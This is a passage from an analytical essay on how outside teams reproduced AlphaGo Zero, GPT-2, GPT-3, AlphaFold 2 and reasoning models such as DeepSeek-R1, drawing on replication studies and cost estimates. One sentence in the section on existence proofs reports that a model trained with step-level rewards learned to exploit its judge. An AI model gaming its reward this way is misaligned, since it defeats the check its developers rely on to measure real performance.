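### Experience and contact

The teams that rebuilt AlphaGo Zero already had experience with computer Go. Pascutto had written a Go program called Leela, and Facebook's team built on its own earlier program, Darkforest. Minigo grew out of an independent implementation of DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper. Wu had experimented with networks trained on human games in a project called GoNN. Their success is much stronger evidence that people who already know the field can work from a good paper than that others can.

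They could also ask DeepMind. In *Alphazero news* (2018), a forum thread, Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, took questions from outsiders. One had noticed that the program's reported chess speed fell from 80,000 positions a second in the first version of the paper to about 60,000 in the final one, and suspected that DeepMind had slowed it down. Lai replied that he believed the first figure came from the opening position and the second from all the moves of the games. As with the question about untried moves, a sentence or two online was enough, and nobody had to visit the laboratory.

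### A follower that improved the method

KataGo needed far less compute than ELF OpenGo. Wu trained it for 19 days on about 27 GPUs and estimates that it learned about 50 times as efficiently. To find out why, he repeated the first two days of training with one improvement removed at a time, and measured how much longer the program needed to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
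| Search thoroughly on a quarter of moves and quickly on the rest, to finish more games | 1.37 |
| Force the search to try unlikely moves, but drop the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25 |
| Let the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Also predict the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Also predict the score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Give the network some facts specific to Go, such as which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55 |

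Together, these factors multiply to about 9.1. The first four, which might also help in other games, multiply to about 3.6. Wu thinks that longer tests would have shown larger effects, and that some of the remaining difference comes from infrastructure and implementation. Some may also come from unnecessary training at Facebook, since Tian and colleagues thought that half as much training at each learning rate might have worked as well. The factor of 50 therefore describes KataGo's efficiency relative to Facebook's rebuild, not to DeepMind's own program, whose hardware was too different for a precise comparison.

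Even so, a follower with a small fraction of DeepMind's compute had improved on AlphaGo Zero's method within a year and a half. It took several ideas from other followers, including predicting the opponent's reply from Darkforest, starting with small networks from Leela Zero, and one of its settings from SAI, another rebuild. DeepMind's paper gave all these people a common starting point, and they published what they learned. Keeping its own tricks for AlphaGo Zero unpublished would have given a laboratory little protection from competitors who were inventing different ones.

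KataGo kept improving. By 2022 it had used more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, about 30 times as many as Wu's original run, and was the strongest publicly available Go program, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The paper nevertheless describes opponents trained to beat KataGo by exploiting its mistakes. The method has become routine. *MiniZero* (2023) compares AlphaZero with its successors in one shared program, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes a version from a student course project whose code a reader can understand in an afternoon. DeepMind has still not released its own code, according to the textbook.

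### Why Go was an easy case

Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, see these rebuilds as a model for checking other research. They describe how Leela Chess Zero, also built without DeepMind's code, beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018 and won a computer chess cup in February 2019. They say that attempts to copy the original AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, had made no progress because the games were hard to obtain. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind pointed readers to a public collection of such games. AlphaGo Zero was also a simpler program, with one network instead of two.

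Still, self-play removed an obstacle that most replications face. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can generate unlimited training data and score every game correctly. A team copying a language model from its paper has to guess which texts the developer collected and how it filtered them, and may also lack the compute for a single full-sized run. KataGo's reduction in compute also came partly from features of Go. Wu could break a result down into who owned each point on the board, but conversations and computer programs have no obvious equivalent.

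Developers could judge how well they had succeeded only by playing their programs against outside opponents. Tian and colleagues found that ratings from a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to be inflated, because each network only has to beat the one before it. Matches between different programs can also mislead. Facebook (2018) first announced that ELF OpenGo had beaten Leela Zero 200–0, then discovered that it had given Leela Zero too little time to think and corrected the score to 198–2. In the summer of 2018, Minigo's developers knew that something was missing from their program because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were free to download and kept beating it.

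## Open reproductions of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Unlike the Go programmers, people copying OpenAI's language models could not generate their own training data. OpenAI published papers on GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, but it withheld the largest GPT-2 model for nine months and offered GPT-3 only as an online service. Students, volunteers and large companies tried to rebuild the models.

### Two student copies of GPT-2

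OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and released only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the other three in May, August and November, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes.

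The delay could prevent misuse only if others could not build the model in the meantime. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it did not report how closely their models matched the original. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, which gave motivated people enough to build the full model themselves.

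Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made one of the public attempts to reproduce GPT-2. He had taught himself machine learning and had never used a Transformer or Google's TPU chips. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which he wrote as ConnorJL, he estimated that he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project. Google gave him free use of a cluster more powerful than OpenAI's, and he trained the model on it for about a week.

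He followed the paper as closely as he could, but could not tell from it how OpenAI had lowered the learning rate during training, used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), or joined texts together before feeding them to the model. He also had to replace the optimiser, Adam, because it needed more memory than his chips had, and he had "no idea" how OpenAI had made it fit.

Leahy at first thought he had succeeded, because his hardware was at least as good as OpenAI's and his code followed the paper closely. OpenAI then helped him measure the model properly, and he published the resulting perplexities in an *Addendum*.

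| Test (lower is better) | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the difference means his model typically gave the right answer about a thirteenth of the probability that GPT-2 did. Leahy doubted that it wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest model. He blamed his training setup and hyperparameters, and believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them. But he had meanwhile decided, after talking to other researchers, that releasing the model would be wrong, and he stopped work on it, so nobody knows whether the fixes would have been enough. Minigo's developers learned from repeated losses that their program was weak, but Leahy missed the problem in his own tests, partly because he had let training text into the test data.

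Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did much better. They also had no experience with language models and used free Google chips, for a training run that would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they started from the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its hyperparameters.

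The students still had to rebuild the dataset. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but had published little about how it cleaned them. The students removed near-duplicates, Wikipedia pages and anything shorter than 128 tokens. A sample that OpenAI released later contained texts as short as 40 tokens, so their cut-off was too high. They tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with questions, without success. Even so, their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

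The students therefore managed without any contact with the original team, which none of Collins's laser builders had done. They had somebody else's working code for a similar model, Grover, with settings already tuned. Leahy lacked tuned settings, but the two attempts differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap between them to Grover. Gokaslan later said that a high-school student could do it with enough money and Megatron, Nvidia's publicly released training software.

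### What GPT-2 costs now

OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 took 32 Google chips a week and cost about $43,000 at 2019 prices, according to Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2026). Karpathy writes small open programs for training such models. When he launched one of them, nanochat, in 2025, it needed about 12 hours on eight H100 chips to do slightly better than GPT-2. Willison priced the eight chips at around $24 an hour. By January 2026 the run took three hours and cost $73, a 600-fold fall from the original cost, or about 2.5-fold a year. In March, switching to a different public dataset cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Apidog, a software company, gives a later record of 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same rental price.

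Some of this fall comes from better chips. A public contest to train a model as good as the smallest GPT-2 removes that factor by timing every entry on the same eight H100s. In early 2024, Karpathy's program llm.c needed the equivalent of 45 minutes. Contestants had cut that to three minutes by January 2025. The record fell to 81.2 seconds in May 2026 (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*) and to 77.34 seconds the next month, according to a post in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). Better methods have therefore made training about 35 times as fast. Willison (2024) reported that training this model cost $20 on older chips, and 77 seconds on the eight H100s costs about 50 cents.

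Much of the knowledge behind these records is in code rather than papers. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) notes that contestants had published many of the recent improvements only in the contest's repository. A newcomer can download the repository and copy all of these improvements, but it doesn't include everything that failed. The students who set the May record tried dozens of ideas that didn't work before they gained 0.6 seconds.

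Researchers in 2026 don't need to know how OpenAI lowered its learning rate in 2019, because Karpathy's programs emulate GPT-2 with newer designs and different data. A follower who waits long enough gets a better training method than the one it set out to copy. For a company trying to keep a lead, however, the relevant period was the first few months, when the students had to work from the paper and Grover's code.

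### GPT-3 and its followers

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the $6ND$ rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), which was more than Google's free programme could supply.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, counts a model as a replication of GPT-3 if its developers trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of GPT-3 on the same tests. By that definition, replication took 23 months, from OpenAI's paper in May 2020 to Meta's publication of OPT-175B in May 2022.

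Emulation was much faster. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about four months, so the seven-month gap understates its technical lead. He thinks DeepMind and Google already had the necessary engineers, data and computers, and had mainly lacked the insight that scaling up language models would be worthwhile.

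EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy had co-founded, set out to replicate GPT-3 and release it. Its members trained several models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, then one with 6 billion, and in February 2022 released GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, provided the chips for free. GPT-NeoX-20B took about 30% as much compute to train as GPT-3 and performed clearly worse.

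Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, told Cottier that a lack of compute had held the team back more than a lack of talent. Cottier estimated a 65% chance that the team could have replicated GPT-3 by then with enough compute, but he added that people easily underestimate such a task before they have done it.

Meta's team had about 1,000 A100 chips, Nvidia's best at the time, and had a trained model about 78 days after starting the project. Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, lists some of the remedies the engineers tried when training was unstable. They changed the learning rate and the limit on gradient size, switched to a simpler optimiser and back, and installed a newer version of Megatron, repeatedly restarting from a recent saved copy of the model.

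Meta published the team's logbook of failures and restarts along with the model. The invented recipe at the start included almost nothing about such events. The logbook shows what goes wrong in a large run and what experienced people try. It is harder to tell which remedies worked, because the engineers applied them one after another to a single run and could not afford a second run without them.

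Two other open models followed within months, neither an exact copy of GPT-3. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in many languages, came from a collaboration of academic, industrial and independent researchers that the company Hugging Face helped start. French public agencies paid about $3 million for its compute. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, worked in English and Chinese. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one point on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and by larger margins on two other tests. Cottier suspected that they had chosen tests that favored their model, but still thought it was probably better than GPT-3.

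### Compute first, expertise second

Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and its replication are as follows, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The second row is the least certain because it depends on his judgement that a project's total compute is two to five times that of its final run, and neither company published the real figure.

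Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from faster chips and, it seems, better use of them. Meta's A100s had 2.5 times the peak speed of OpenAI's V100s at a similar rental price. Cottier later added that Meta also seems to have got 47% of its chips' peak speed, where OpenAI got 21%. If the two figures are comparable, these differences together account for a factor of about 5.6. Using public software, Meta had thus become more efficient than OpenAI, the leader, had been two years earlier.

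A team willing to depart from GPT-3's design could save more. In March 2022 DeepMind published a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

For GPT-3 the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so having too little data raised its loss far more than having too few parameters. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should reach the same loss with a third of the compute. Meta copied a mistake that OpenAI did not know it had made when it copied GPT-3's size and token count. However, the formula predicts loss, and two models with the same loss can perform differently on particular tasks.

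Cottier concludes that access to compute was the main obstacle to following GPT-3 with similar models, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. He does not consider data or algorithmic insights significant bottlenecks. He estimates that an average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. He also found that every one of these models came from a company with more than $10 million in capital or from a partnership with one.

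Neither fact settles the ranking. Cottier concedes that salaries do not measure how hard it is to find people who have done the work before. The companies that could afford the chips also employed most of those people, so a survey of who succeeded cannot separate the effect of money from that of skill. EleutherAI is better evidence for Cottier's view, because it had some skill but little money, and Black blamed the shortage of compute.

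### Exchanging know-how for money

Cottier also proposed a formula for how far money can replace skill. A project's compute budget is

$$B = K \times Q \times \frac{D}{U} \times C.$$

Here $Q$ is the number of operations in the final run, and $C$ is the list price of one operation on a rented chip working at its full theoretical speed. No team gets full speed, so the formula divides by the utilisation $U$, the fraction that the team achieves. $D$ is the fraction of the list price that it actually pays. (It has nothing to do with the number of tokens.) $K$ is the total compute divided by the compute for the final run, so a team that runs many experiments or has to start again has a high $K$. Cottier collects the three terms that depend on the team into a "talent factor",

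$$F = \frac{U}{K D} = \frac{Q C}{B}.$$

For GPT-3 on A100s at Google's 2022 prices, $QC$ is about 816,000 dollars. A team therefore needs a talent factor of about 0.82 if its budget is 1 million dollars, or about 0.08 if its budget is 10 million. Cottier gives examples of teams that would meet each requirement.

| | Leading laboratory, 1 million dollars | Newcomer, 10 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
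| Utilisation, $U$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total compute over final run, $K$ | 2 | 5 |
| Fraction of list price, $D$ | 0.3 (owns its chips) | 0.63 (rents for a year) |
| Talent factor, $F$ | 0.83 | 0.095 |

He thought the newcomer could be a team of four with two years' combined experience of training models with at least a billion parameters. At the time, Google was the only developer he knew of that had reached a utilisation of 0.5.

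"Talent factor" is a misleading name, since $D$ mostly depends on whether a team owns a data centre. If both teams rented at 0.63 of the list price, the skilled one would need about 2.1 million dollars and the newcomer about 8.6 million. Know-how would then save about 6.5 million dollars on a model like GPT-3, or roughly three quarters of the bill. If the ratio stayed the same, it would save about 650 million on a run 100 times as large.

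EleutherAI's figures were better than those of Cottier's newcomer. GPT-NeoX-20B reached a utilisation of 0.38, and preliminary work took only a third of the project's compute, which makes $K$ about 1.5. Stella Biderman, a main contributor, told Cottier that the team had learned from training its smaller models and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the end, she said, they "took our best guess and probably got a bit lucky". Talking to experienced researchers may therefore have saved compute, as a conversation would have saved the laser builders money, though nobody knows how much of the low $K$ was luck.

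Cottier is 70% confident in these conclusions, give or take a factor of two in the budget and the experience required. A deeper problem is that, in his formula, a team that lacks know-how pays more but always succeeds. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and ended up with a far worse model. Under the formula, his run would be a preliminary experiment and he would have to pay for another, which is reasonable if he had really found the faults. The formula does not cover a team that cannot find them or runs out of time. Cottier acknowledges that he left out how long a project takes, which determines a team's lead.

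### Did the copies match GPT-3?

Cottier judged OPT-175B a successful replication of GPT-3. Yang called both OPT and BLOOM failures because they did not match the scores in OpenAI's paper despite being at least as large as GPT-3. Meta's paper reported that OPT matched GPT-3 on some tests, but Yang doubted that it did so across the wider range of tasks on which OpenAI had tested GPT-3.

The disagreement is partly about which version of GPT-3 to compare with. Yang relied heavily on users' experience and on HELM, a broad set of tests, and both mostly concerned the versions OpenAI was then selling, which it had also trained on code and human feedback. Yang points out that versions of OPT and BLOOM with extra training to follow instructions were also much worse than OpenAI's, but that comparison depends on the quality of the extra training too. It shows that OpenAI was still ahead at the start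 of 2023, and is weaker evidence that Meta had failed to reproduce the 2020 model.

Yang's first explanation for any shortfall in the copies is their training data. OpenAI used a classifier to remove low-quality web pages, but the developers of OPT and BLOOM did not. OPT's training text still contained many duplicates, while BLOOM's relied too much on academic datasets and too little on the general web. OPT's corpus was also small, at 180 billion tokens. The model went through it about 1.7 times to reach 300 billion training tokens, the same number that GPT-3 drew from a corpus of 500 billion.

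Yang's other main suspected cause is the number format. Meta trained OPT in float16, which cannot represent very large values, so a spike in the loss can push a calculation out of range. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers a much wider range. BLOOM's developers had trouble with float16 in early experiments and added a normalisation step to steady the training. They switched to bfloat16 for the real run but kept the extra step, which probably made the model worse at tasks for which it had seen no examples. Google used bfloat16 for its successful model PaLM. When the loss spiked, its engineers restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data.

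But the number format can't fully explain OPT's instability. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, which do not support bfloat16, so it presumably also used float16 and found a way to keep the run stable. It did not publish the method. This is a good candidate for knowledge that gave OpenAI a real advantage, although we can't tell whether the stability came from a trick that could be explained in a sentence, an engineer's judgement or luck.

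OpenAI had disclosed other items on the list. It had reported that it filtered its web pages with a classifier and that it started with small batches and gradually enlarged them, whereas OPT and BLOOM used a constant batch size. Their developers had much the same trouble as the Minigo team, which had access to the right resignation rate but tried others first. The OPT and BLOOM developers could read what OpenAI had done but not how much each choice mattered, and they lacked the details needed to copy its filter.

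Yang inferred all these causes by comparing papers on four large models. Because the models differ in a dozen ways, the comparison cannot show which differences mattered, and nobody had run the ablations. Yang thought the public community could probably reproduce GPT-3 eventually by trying enough settings, but a single attempt took about 1,000 A100s at least two months. Developers of open models have since far surpassed GPT-3 with other data and designs, so there is now little reason to pay for experiments that would show which explanation was right.

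## Knowing that it can be done: AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models

Google and DeepMind could probably have trained a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. According to Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities, they mainly lacked the conviction that scaling up would be worthwhile, which GPT-3 gave them. Cottier doubts that anything else OpenAI published about the model made much difference to either lab.

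For them GPT-3 was mainly an existence proof, meaning a public result showing that somebody has reached a capability, however much or little it reveals about the method. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped up its followers in general, ahead of donated compute and free training software. He estimates that knowing all the hyperparameters saves a follower about 8% of the total compute (with a 90% interval of 1 to 20%). These figures rest largely on his judgement. All the developers he studied also published details of their training, so we can't tell from his cases how far a follower gets with little more than an existence proof.

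### What a follower gains

Knowing that a result is possible can make a project worth funding. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. A laboratory that gives it a one in ten chance expects to get back $5 million, so it turns the project down. If a competitor then succeeds and the laboratory raises its estimate to one in two, it expects $25 million and goes ahead, although it has learned nothing about the method.

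It also gives a team a reason to continue after failures. Let $p$ be the team's initial belief that the goal is possible, and let $q$ be the chance that any one attempt succeeds if it is. After $n$ failures, the team should believe that the goal is possible with probability

$$\frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$, five failures lower the probability that the task can be done to about 25%, and ten lower it to about 10%. A sensible team would stop at some point. A team that has seen a competitor succeed starts with $p = 1$, so it can conclude from its failures only that its own approach is wrong or that the task is hard.

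Finally, the effect of knowing only that a result is possible is hard to isolate, because an announcement usually gives other researchers some hint about the method too.

### AlphaFold 2

In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a competition in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind published the full method the following July. Until then, outsiders did not know the exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). They knew only that the program compared the sequences of related proteins, used attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer combines information from different positions), and produced the shape directly with a module that handles rotations of the protein consistently.

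An academic team built its own program, RoseTTAFold, from that outline and published it on the same day as DeepMind's paper. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of similarity to the true shape, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 V100 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's compute, so some of the ten-point gap may come from the smaller amount of compute rather than missing knowledge.

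The team was at the University of Washington, whose researchers had worked on protein structure for decades. Like the people who rebuilt AlphaGo Zero, they were among the best-prepared groups to attempt such work, and a weaker group might have made no progress with the same outline.

DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in detail in May 2024 but did not release the code until November. In the meantime, the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery released their own versions and reported comparable accuracy on some tests. Both teams had a long paper to work from, so their success is better evidence about rebuilding a system from a paper than about the effect of knowing that it can be done.

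### OpenAI's o1 and its followers

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It published graphs showing that o1's scores rose with more training and with more computation when answering, but it did not publish the training method.

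Outsiders could use o1, but they could not fully reproduce even OpenAI's graph for thinking time. Oderinwale describes how they asked the model to think for set periods, worked out from their bills how many tokens it had used, and estimated its score under majority voting. Their results came close to OpenAI's but diverged at higher amounts of compute.

Building a similar model turned out to be easier. Alibaba and Google released reasoning models before the end of 2024, and DeepSeek and Moonshot followed in January 2025. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had built one internally within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was longer than these dates suggest.

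DeepSeek's model, R1, scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the December version of OpenAI's o1. The two were also close on competitive programming. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, o1 was clearly ahead, with 47.0% to R1's 30.1%. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reports these figures, was also the first detailed public account of how to train a model of this standard.

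### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero. It started from its own pre-trained model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The training program samples a group of $G$ answers to each problem and gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which for mathematics is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. It then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

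$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, by increasing the average of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big].$$

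The clipped part is the same as in PPO, and $\rho_i$ is again the new probability divided by the old one. $D_i$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving.

This method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict from a half-finished answer how good the finished one will be. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Guo and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was 0.95, a common default, but nearly as well once they changed it to 1.0. Researchers who relied on the default could easily have blamed PPO rather than the setting.

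R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed languages and its answers were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard (quality of general answers) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| 1. Train the original model on thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, after people and another model had tidied them up | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| 2. Use GRPO on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 73.2 |
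| 3. Train the original model again, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| 4. Use GRPO on all kinds of task, with a learned judge where no program can check the answer | 79.8 | 92.3 |

The four stages made R1 much more pleasant to use but barely improved its mathematics. A competitor interested only in mathematics could have stopped at R1-Zero. All this training cost about $294,000 at an assumed rental price for the chips. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the pre-training of the original model, and few competitors had an equivalent model.

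### What the recipe left out

In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a study of how the model reasons, noted that nobody outside DeepSeek knew which data the company had used for the second stage or exactly what the tidied-up solutions in the first stage contained.

A team led from ByteDance and Tsinghua University had already tried the method (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024 after applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model that anyone could download. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team applied plain GRPO to the same model and got 30%, then added five changes one at a time.

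| Change | Problem it addresses | Score after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | Sound reasoning counted as wrong because the program had cut it off | 36 |
| Let probabilities rise further in one update | The model settled too early on a few ways of answering | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | Answers grew too long | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Each token in a long answer counted for less than one in a short answer | 42 |
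| Skip problems where all the answers are right or all are wrong | Every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing | 50 |

The change to clipping shows that a single number can matter. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012 in one update. The limit has no effect on a token with a probability of 0.9, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Likely tokens therefore become near-certain, while unlikely ones gain little probability. Yu and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 for the upper limit and kept it at 0.2 for the lower one.

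Each score is an average over 32 attempts at the test, which removes much of the random variation in the model's answers but doesn't account for variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the smaller gains in the table may be noise, though a rise of 20 points is much harder to attribute to chance. The gains might also have differed if the changes had been added in another order.

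Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details, and cited several other groups that had similar trouble. They seem to have been at least partly right. A later, expanded version of the R1 paper credits one researcher with a "large PPO clipping strategy" and gives an $\varepsilon$ of 10 for the first round of reinforcement learning on R1. With that setting, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.11 in one update, so DeepSeek had evidently also found the usual limit too tight. But even in the expanded paper, the list of settings for the Qwen2.5-32B run omits $\varepsilon$.

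DeepSeek did not necessarily use all five changes and leave them unreported. Its Qwen2.5-32B run allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, while Yu and colleagues stopped at 20,480, so it would have cut off fewer answers. It trained on programming and science problems as well as mathematics. Yu and colleagues probably fixed some problems that DeepSeek had avoided by other means, which makes their result an emulation of DeepSeek's rather than a replication.

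Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open project from early 2025, started from the same model but trained it using PPO, with the setting of 1.0 and no penalty for moving away from the reference copy. It reported a slightly higher AIME score than DeepSeek's, so GRPO was apparently one of several methods that would work.

The missing details delayed a well-equipped team by only a couple of months, since *DAPO* came out in March 2025, eight weeks after R1. The team released its code and data, which made its own discoveries explicit. DeepSeek published a fuller account in *Nature* that September, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports, but by then followers had working methods of their own. The expanded paper breaks the reinforcement-learning data down by subject, including 26,000 mathematics problems, and explains how DeepSeek prepared the first-stage solutions.

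### Other explanations for the speed

Laboratories may have been about to build reasoning models anyway. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and other researchers had trained models on the models' own successful reasoning as early as 2022. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the path from GRPO to R1, identifies the new idea as dropping the worked examples that DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning had depended on. That change seems small, but a laboratory has to believe it will work before spending heavily on it.

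DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with two smaller models repeatedly failed to bring meaningful gains on AIME, and the method worked only after the team moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters. A team unsure whether reinforcement learning could produce such reasoning might have given up after the first failures. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they persisted because of o1, or when they ran these experiments.

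Cottier thinks independent discovery played little part in the case of GPT-3. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken about six months to find either the capabilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. A similar estimate for o1 would need dated records of what laboratories were trying before September 2024.

Followers may also have trained on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek concedes that the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denies adding any deliberately. But that data ended in July 2024, before o1 came out, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek also ran a control experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from August 2024 that could not have been trained on o1's answers. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024,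 compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version trained to follow instructions. On the 2025 questions, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without copying o1. It is weaker evidence about R1 itself, which scored far higher, and it comes from DeepSeek, the company with the most interest in the answer. The wording also leaves unclear whether DeepSeek merely chose a model older than o1 or ran the experiment before o1 appeared. If it ran the experiment before then, it already had the central idea and needed o1 much less.

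Staff may also have talked to people at other labs. Epoch AI lists gossip and job moves among the ways that methods spread, but doesn't try to measure them. Gossip could plausibly explain a very fast response from Anthropic, whose researchers live and work near OpenAI's. It is a less obvious explanation for DeepSeek, which is in Hangzhou, but nobody can rule it out.

The explanations are compatible. For DeepSeek, I would put most weight on both the existing ingredients and a signal about which of them deserved a large investment.

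### Where an existence proof does not help

An existence proof removes doubt that a result is possible, so it helps little when something else is holding a follower back. EleutherAI knew that GPT-3 was possible but lacked the chips to copy it.

Knowing that something can be done doesn't help competitors with an improvement they never see. If a laboratory halves the cost of training a model, the finished model looks the same, so competitors don't know there is anything to replicate. Small gains are hard to use even when a laboratory announces them, because of the experimenters' regress: a competitor who cannot reproduce a gain cannot tell whether the claim is wrong or the attempt was flawed. By contrast, o1 was a convincing existence proof because anyone could give it a hard problem and check the answer.

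Even a convincing demonstration that something can be done does not rule out most of the approaches that fail. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the judge. It also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team could not train a network to evaluate them well enough. Either approach would have been a reasonable guess from o1's announcement. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek published these failures, while warning that the approaches might still work for someone else. Later teams could therefore learn some of what had not worked, which o1's success could not have shown them.

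## Know-how in running large training projects

Training a large model requires keeping hundreds or thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips to train Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, at a cost of $2.75 million if each chip-hour is priced at $2. The paper gives the elapsed time because developers usually publish only the price of the chip-hours, such as DeepSeek's $5.576 million for V3. The 56 days include crashes, restarts, tests between stages, and at least a day lost to instability during reinforcement learning. Most of what a team must know to complete such a run concerns these interruptions, which a paper about the finished model can omit entirely.

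### Predicting a large run from small ones

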